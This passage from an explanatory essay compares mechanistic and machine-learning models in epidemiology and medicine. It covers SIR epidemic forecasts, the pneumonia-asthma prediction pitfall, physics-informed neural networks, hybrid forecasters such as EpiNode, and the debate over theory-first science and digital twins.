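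The Pancreas4ALL trial did isolate the effect of announcing meals. Sixteen adolescents with type 1 diabetes at a camp used an open-source system for three days in each of three ways: entering the grams of carbohydrate, announcing only that they were eating, and announcing nothing. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports an average time in range between 79.9% and 83.3% for all three. The trial was too small and short to rule out a moderate difference, and results from a supervised camp may not hold in ordinary life.

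## What a mechanistic model adds to a learned one

Loop's mechanistic forecaster chose better insulin doses than a neural network that forecast ordinary readings more accurately, partly because its equations state that insulin lowers glucose. More generally, a mechanism can supply four things that a model fitted only to past data may lack:

- behaviour outside the range of the data
- the effect of an action that nobody has taken yet
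- constraints that make up for scarce data
- an explanation that researchers can check

All four depend on the mechanism being at least roughly right, and on someone being able to find its parameters.

### An epidemic beyond the range of the data

Suppose 1% of a city has caught a new infection and the total doubles every three days. An exponential curve fitted to the case counts will keep doubling. Going from 1% to 100% takes about 6.6 doublings, so the forecast passes 100% of the city's population after about 20 days.

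A real epidemic slows down because it runs out of people to infect. The simplest model with this property is the SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infectious and removed (recovered or dead). Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, write it as

dS/dt = −R₀ S I

dI/dt = R₀ S I − I

S is the share of people who can still catch the disease, and I is the share who are infectious. R₀ is the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The unit of time is the average infectious period. With R₀ = 2 and an infectious period of 4.3 days, infections in this model also double every three days at first.

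| Day | Ever infected, if doubling continues | Ever infected, SIR model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 4% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 16% | 13% |
| 18 | 64% | 33% |
| 20 | 100% | 41% |
| 30 | – | 69% |
| End | – | 80% |

On day 6 the two forecasts differ by less than the error in any real case count, so we can't tell from the early data which is right. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that people can't catch the disease twice.

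The final 80% doesn't require solving the equations over time. If a share ρ of the city eventually catches the disease, and each of those people makes R₀ infectious contacts at random, the average resident receives R₀ρ of them. The chance of receiving none is e^(−R₀ρ), and this must equal the share who escape:

1 − ρ = e^(−R₀ρ)

For R₀ = 2, the solution is ρ = 0.80. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* notes that the formula also holds for some models more complicated than SIR, including ones with a delay before people become infectious. A modeller can therefore get some details of the timing wrong and still predict the total correctly.

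Learned models need not extrapolate as badly as the doubling curve. A network trained on hundreds of complete epidemics would have many examples of growth slowing. But a new disease may have no such records, and a learned model can go wrong even for a familiar one. *Big data need big theory too* (Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield, 2016) gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches and overestimated the peak.

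### When people change their behaviour

The SIR model assumes that people go on meeting each other at the same rate throughout. During a frightening epidemic they don't. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, measured how much this matters by fitting models to daily COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and Washington, DC, from March to July 2020. One model had a constant transmission rate. In three others, the rate fell as deaths rose, for example as

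transmission rate = β₀ e^(−ζD)

where β₀ is the rate before anyone reacts, D is deaths per day and ζ is how strongly people respond. At the strongest response they allowed, 10 deaths a day cut transmission to 61% of its starting rate and 50 deaths a day cut it to 8%.

Each of the three behavioural models fitted better than the constant-rate model in at least 18 of the 20 places. In every place, the constant-rate model gave a lower R₀ than the main behavioural model (by 1.26 in the median place) but a higher total of infections (by about 3 percentage points). Both errors arise because the constant-rate model uses one transmission rate throughout. Fitting that rate to both the fast early growth and the later, cautious months gives an intermediate value, so R₀ is too low. With a constant rate, the epidemic can also end only by depleting susceptible people, so more of them must be infected.

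Nobody knows the true R₀ or number of infections in these states, so the evidence that the constant-rate model is the one in error comes from simulated epidemics in which behaviour changed. The constant-rate model made the same two mistakes there. Pant and colleagues also selected places with one clear wave and fitted the models after it was over. Adding behaviour makes the mechanism more realistic, but a forecaster in the first weeks would have had to guess the added parameter, ζ, because people had not yet reacted to many deaths.

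### The effect of an action not yet taken

A mechanistic model can also forecast what would happen if people did something new. Gog and Hollingsworth extended the final-size formula to cover measures, such as a lockdown, that cut transmission by a fixed share and stay in force. In the city above, a 30% cut from the start would reduce the final share infected from 80% to 51%. If the city waited to act until 20% of people had been infected, the final share would be 59%. UK government advisers saw simple calculations like these in February 2020, and Gog and Hollingsworth recommend them as a check on more elaborate simulations.

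Someone has to estimate from contact surveys or earlier closures how much a particular lockdown will cut transmission, for example by 30%, and the mechanistic model then works out the consequences. *EINNs* (2022), which describes a way to build epidemic equations into neural networks, still leaves long-range questions such as "what will happen if schools are closed?" to mechanistic models.

The best-known example of a learned model failing on this kind of question comes from pneumonia care. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data did show this pattern, but only because of how these patients were treated. Pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so hospitals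 often sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

In a hypothetical example, 11% of patients without asthma die. With ordinary care, 20% of patients with asthma would die, but intensive care cuts this to 8%. The records show only the 11% and 8% death rates, so a model trained on them correctly ranks patients with asthma as lower risk. If a hospital then sends them home because of their low score, their risk rises to at least 20%. Ten times as many records would only make the 8% estimate more precise.

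A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using it on patients. They could have removed the asthma pattern once they knew about it, but they could not see what other patterns like it the network had learned.

Researchers have responded in two ways. The first is to use models that people can inspect. In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his colleagues returned to the same problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each risk factor. It was about as accurate as the most complex models, and a doctor could see the asthma term and correct it. Microsoft later released software for building such models. The second is to be explicit about treatment. TRIPOD, a widely used checklist for papers on medical prediction models, includes an item on reporting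 the treatments patients received, and statisticians have developed methods for estimating a patient's risk under a stated treatment. These methods need randomised trials, or good information about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

Inspection helps only if the person doing it knows enough medicine to find the pattern suspicious. In this case, doctors' existing knowledge of lungs supplied the mechanism, without any equations.

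### Constraints when data are scarce

Equations rule out most of the curves that a flexible network could draw, so the network needs fewer data to choose among the rest. A common way to use them is to train the network on two kinds of error at once:

training error = (misfit to the data) + w × (violation of the equations)

The weight w sets how closely the network must follow the equations. The second term needs no observations, so it can apply to future dates.

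Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated epidemics in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*. Without the second term, networks trained on the first fifth of an SIR epidemic fitted that part almost exactly but failed to forecast the rest, even though they received the numbers of susceptible, infectious and recovered people. With the second term, the forecasts were accurate even when the network received only the number of infectious people.

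The advantage disappeared with a slightly harder disease model, SIRS, in which people gradually lose their immunity and become susceptible again. The network still did well when it had data on every group, but not when it had only infection data. Real surveillance resembles the second case, since health agencies count some of the sick and rarely know how many people are immune. These tests also favour the mechanistic approach, because the data came from the same equations used to constrain the network.

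### An explanation that can be checked

The parameters of a mechanistic model represent real-world quantities. If an epidemic model uses an infectious period of 4.3 days, doctors can check that figure by testing patients daily. A neural network's weights usually don't represent anything that can be checked this way.

A learned model can predict accurately without having found the underlying rule. *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI* (Coveney and Highfield, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a large model on the paths of planets and other orbiting bodies. When they adapted it to new physics tasks, it did not apply Newton's laws and appeared to rely on shortcuts specific to each task. In medicine, *From hype to reality* (Fröhlich, Balling and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers can often build many different sets of biological markers that separate the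 same patients about equally well, so the markers in any one set needn't cause the disease.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Mechanistic Models to AI Synergy*, a review published in October, that a mechanistic model's agreement with observations does not validate the causes it assumes. To test those causes, researchers have to intervene in the system and see whether it responds as the model predicts. A mechanistic model has the advantage of making predictions specific enough for such a test to disprove.

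### Parameters that data cannot determine

Very different mechanisms can produce identical data. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* shows that reported cases alone aren't enough to separate how fast a disease spreads, what share of infections gets reported, and how many people were immune at the start.

Two invented epidemics illustrate this:

| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
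|---|---|---|
| Immune at the start | None | Half |
| R₀ | 2 | 4 |
| Share of infections reported | 10% | 20% |
| Share of people infected in the end | 80% | 40% |

Epidemic B has half as many people to infect and half as many infections as epidemic A, but each infectious contact is twice as likely and the health service records twice the share of infections. If the infectious period is the same in both, the daily reported cases are identical throughout, so no amount of case data, however precise, could distinguish the two.

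This makes no difference to a forecast of next week's reported cases, but it matters a great deal for other questions. If 1,000 people die, the disease is twice as deadly per infection in B as in A. If everyone's earlier immunity wore off, a new epidemic with the same R₀ as before would infect 80% of people in A and 98% in B. A different kind of measurement, a blood survey of immunity before the outbreak, would show which epidemic it was.

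Parameters can also be hard to estimate from real data even when perfect data would determine them. Early in an outbreak, case counts mainly show the growth rate. Infections that double every three days are consistent with an R₀ of 2 and an infectious period of 4.3 days, or with an R₀ of 3 and a period of 8.7 days. In the SIR model, the first pair of values leads to 80% of the population eventually being infected, and the second to 94%. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* reports that the parameters describing the mechanism are among the last things a modeller learns, which makes the SIR model better at short-term forecasts than at describing the disease.

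Uncertain parameters can also bias a forecast. In *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, SIR models fitted to simulated hospital admissions from the exponential growth phase generally overestimated the peak, even though an SIR model had generated the data. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because each new group of people in the model brings new parameters. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, too many features can lead to overfitting early in an epidemic, a problem people more often associate with neural networks.

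The simulated infections described earlier had the same problem, because the equations were of little use without each patient's parameters.

### Ways to combine the two approaches

Huang and colleagues set two conditions for claiming that a hybrid model works. Removing the mechanistic part (an ablation) must make the forecasts worse, and the gain from including it must hold on data that the researchers did not use to build the model. Few of the examples below meet both.

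**A learned model imitates a slow simulation.** Researchers run a detailed mechanistic model many times and train a network to reproduce its results. *Bridging the gap between mechanistic biological models and machine learning surrogates* (Gherman, Abdallah and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can reduce computation by several orders of magnitude. *Digital twins and Big AI* (Coveney, Highfield and colleagues) describes a model trained on three-dimensional simulations of how drugs affect the hearts of virtual people, which is used to study drug safety. An ablation that removes the simulation makes little sense here, since the network would have nothing to learn from. It is more useful to test how closely the network matches the simulation and how closely the simulation matches patients, because the network can't correct the simulation's errors.

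**The equations act as a penalty during training.** *EINNs* applies this approach to epidemics. Su and colleagues adapted it to the SIRS equations and compared it with several other models. The table gives typical errors on a simulated epidemic whose rates change over time and on flu-like illness in the south-eastern United States.

| Model | Simulated epidemic | Real flu-like illness |
|---|---|---|
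| ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 0.818 | 0.022 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.131 | 0.022 |
| KAN-ODEs, a network without epidemic equations | 0.056 | 0.021 |
| EINN with SIRS equations | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| EpiNode | 0.020 | 0.009 |

The penalty helped a great deal when the SIRS equations had generated the data. On real illness data, the penalised network did worse than an ordinary recurrent network and worse than ARIMA. The test is imperfect because the developers of a rival model ran it and had to change the method to fit their data. But the result is what one would expect if the equations are only roughly true and the training forces the network to satisfy them.

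**A network sets the parameters and the equations make the forecast.** EpiNode, Su and colleagues' own model, splits the record of infections into a slow trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder. To forecast, it extends the trend as a straight line and repeats the last seasonal cycle. Neural networks turn these into rates of transmission, recovery and immunity loss that vary from week to week within realistic limits, and the SIRS equations use the rates to calculate infections.

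EpiNode's error on real illness data was less than half that of the next best model. It is less clear that its equations explain the difference. Su and colleagues describe ablations that change how the model splits the record, how many pieces it uses and how far back it looks, but none that removes the SIRS part. The other models also did poorly. Five of them missed the main flu peak by 28 weeks, and simply guessing midwinter would have come much closer. EpiNode has a repeating season built in, but the comparison doesn't include a baseline that just repeats last year's curve.

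EpiNode's explanation is also unreliable. On the simulated epidemic, where the true rates are known, it got the direction of change in transmission right 67% of the time. It did no better than a coin toss for recovery (51%) and immunity loss (41%). Its forecasts were still good, another sign that different combinations of rates can produce nearly the same curve.

Some of the storm-surge systems described earlier use a learned model to correct a mechanistic one, as does a method for choosing drug doses by Hughes and Keizer, which Huang and colleagues review. The usual method takes equations for how the body absorbs and clears a drug and fits them to a patient by combining a few blood measurements with average values for similar people. In the hybrid, a learned model adjusts how much weight the averages get. The hybrid did better than the usual method on the same data. Because both methods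 use the equations, the comparison shows what the learned part added, but not whether a model without equations would have done as well. The hybrid still needs a prospective test in patients.

A learned model proposes a drug molecule, and a physics simulation estimates how tightly it would bind to its target. The estimate guides the next proposals and helps filter out molecules that merely look plausible. Huang and colleagues caution that passing this filter shows only that a molecule is consistent with the assumed physics, so chemists still have to make it and test it.

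Fusion, the earthquake model that starts from ETAS, comes closer to the standard than most of these because it also beat a purely neural model on timing, although only on past data. According to Huang and colleagues, an epidemic system tested in the United States and Japan had its COVID-19 forecasts evaluated on future dates, but their review cites no ablation for it.

### The case for theory first

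Peter Coveney, a chemist, and Roger Highfield, of London's Science Museum, have argued for a decade that science should start from theory. In 2016, with Edward Dougherty, they objected to what they called blind big data, the collection of huge datasets in the hope that patterns will emerge. They argue that learned models fit curves to existing data, so they may interpolate well but can't be trusted outside their training range. They add that even large datasets are tiny compared with the complexity of a living body, and that scientists need theory to decide which data to collect. Physicists, for example, found the Higgs boson in an enormous dataset only because they knew from theory what to look for.

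Learned weather models now match or beat physical equations on most common measures, so an example that Coveney and colleagues used in 2016 is out of date. They wrote, correctly, that equations forecast the weather far better than averages of past records, and they compared forecasting from such averages to predicting one patient's response to a drug from the average of a thousand others. Coveney and Highfield call the claims for learned models contentious because the models do not reproduce the butterfly effect and have trouble with rare extremes. The extremes are the stronger objection. Most learned weather models also depend on a physics model for their training data, so they are a poor example of doing without theory.

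Coveney and Highfield want to combine machine learning with physical laws in what they call "Big AI". Ideally, each parameter would correspond to a physical quantity and each forecast would come with an error range. In medicine the goal is a digital twin, a computer model of one patient that doctors update with the patient's measurements and use to try out treatments. Coveney and colleagues contrast this with models trained on populations, whose forecasts describe people similar to the patient. They report progress on the heart, where researchers have joined a model of the organ to a model of the circulation. *The rise of scientific machine learning* suggests a similar combination, with mechanistic modules for the organs that scientists understand well and learned modules for the rest.

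A digital twin would ease the reference class problem to the extent that it relies on the patient's own measurements. But most of its parameters would still come from other people, because nobody can measure them all in one living body.

### Where theory falls short

The first objection is that the mechanism may be unknown. Coveney and Highfield concede that their approach needs well-understood equations and may struggle with economies and societies, which lack such laws. Much of medicine lacks them too. Selvarajoo (2026), in *Network biology to artificial intelligence*, a paper on drug discovery, observes that models of cells often lack the reaction rates, concentrations and timing needed to make predictions.

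A model built on an incomplete mechanism can predict worse than one with no mechanism. Selvarajoo gives the example of torcetrapib, whose developers reasoned that raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol, would prevent heart disease. The drug raised HDL and lowered LDL, but they had to stop the trial because patients taking it died at a higher rate than those not taking it. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, through a route unrelated to its target. A model containing only the cholesterol mechanism would have missed this effect and predicted that the drug would succeed.

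Forecasts can also be useful without an understanding of the mechanism. de Lorenzo (2024), in *The principle of uncertainty in biology*, writes that molecular biologists long assumed they must understand a principle before applying it, and that machine learning now allows them to go directly to the application. Some twenty years before the 2016 paper, Coveney helped build a method that predicted how long cement slurries take to thicken from their infrared spectra. It became a commercial product, but he says it gave no insight into the mechanism. He tells the story as a warning, though the method presumably gave customers the forecast they wanted.

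Doctors can use MammaPrint, a breast cancer test, without knowing why the 70 genes it measures matter. The test takes a weighted average of the genes' activity to estimate the risk that the cancer will spread. The FDA approved it in 2007, and Fröhlich and colleagues report that a later study showed its value in choosing which patients should have chemotherapy.

Mechanistic models have been used less in the clinic than their advocates' plans suggest. Selvarajoo finds relatively few cases in which a computational model of a biological system directly determined a treatment before it reached patients. Huang and colleagues say that a continuously updated digital twin suitable for making clinical decisions on its own remains a future goal. Learned models are not far ahead. Fröhlich and colleagues counted very few that had changed medical practice by 2018, which they attributed to poor accuracy,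 a lack of prospective trials and the difficulty of interpreting the models.

Automated insulin delivery is the clearest exception, and it had the unusual advantages of short equations and constant sensor feedback. A twin meant to choose a cancer treatment would have far more unknown parameters, and checking its first forecast might take months.
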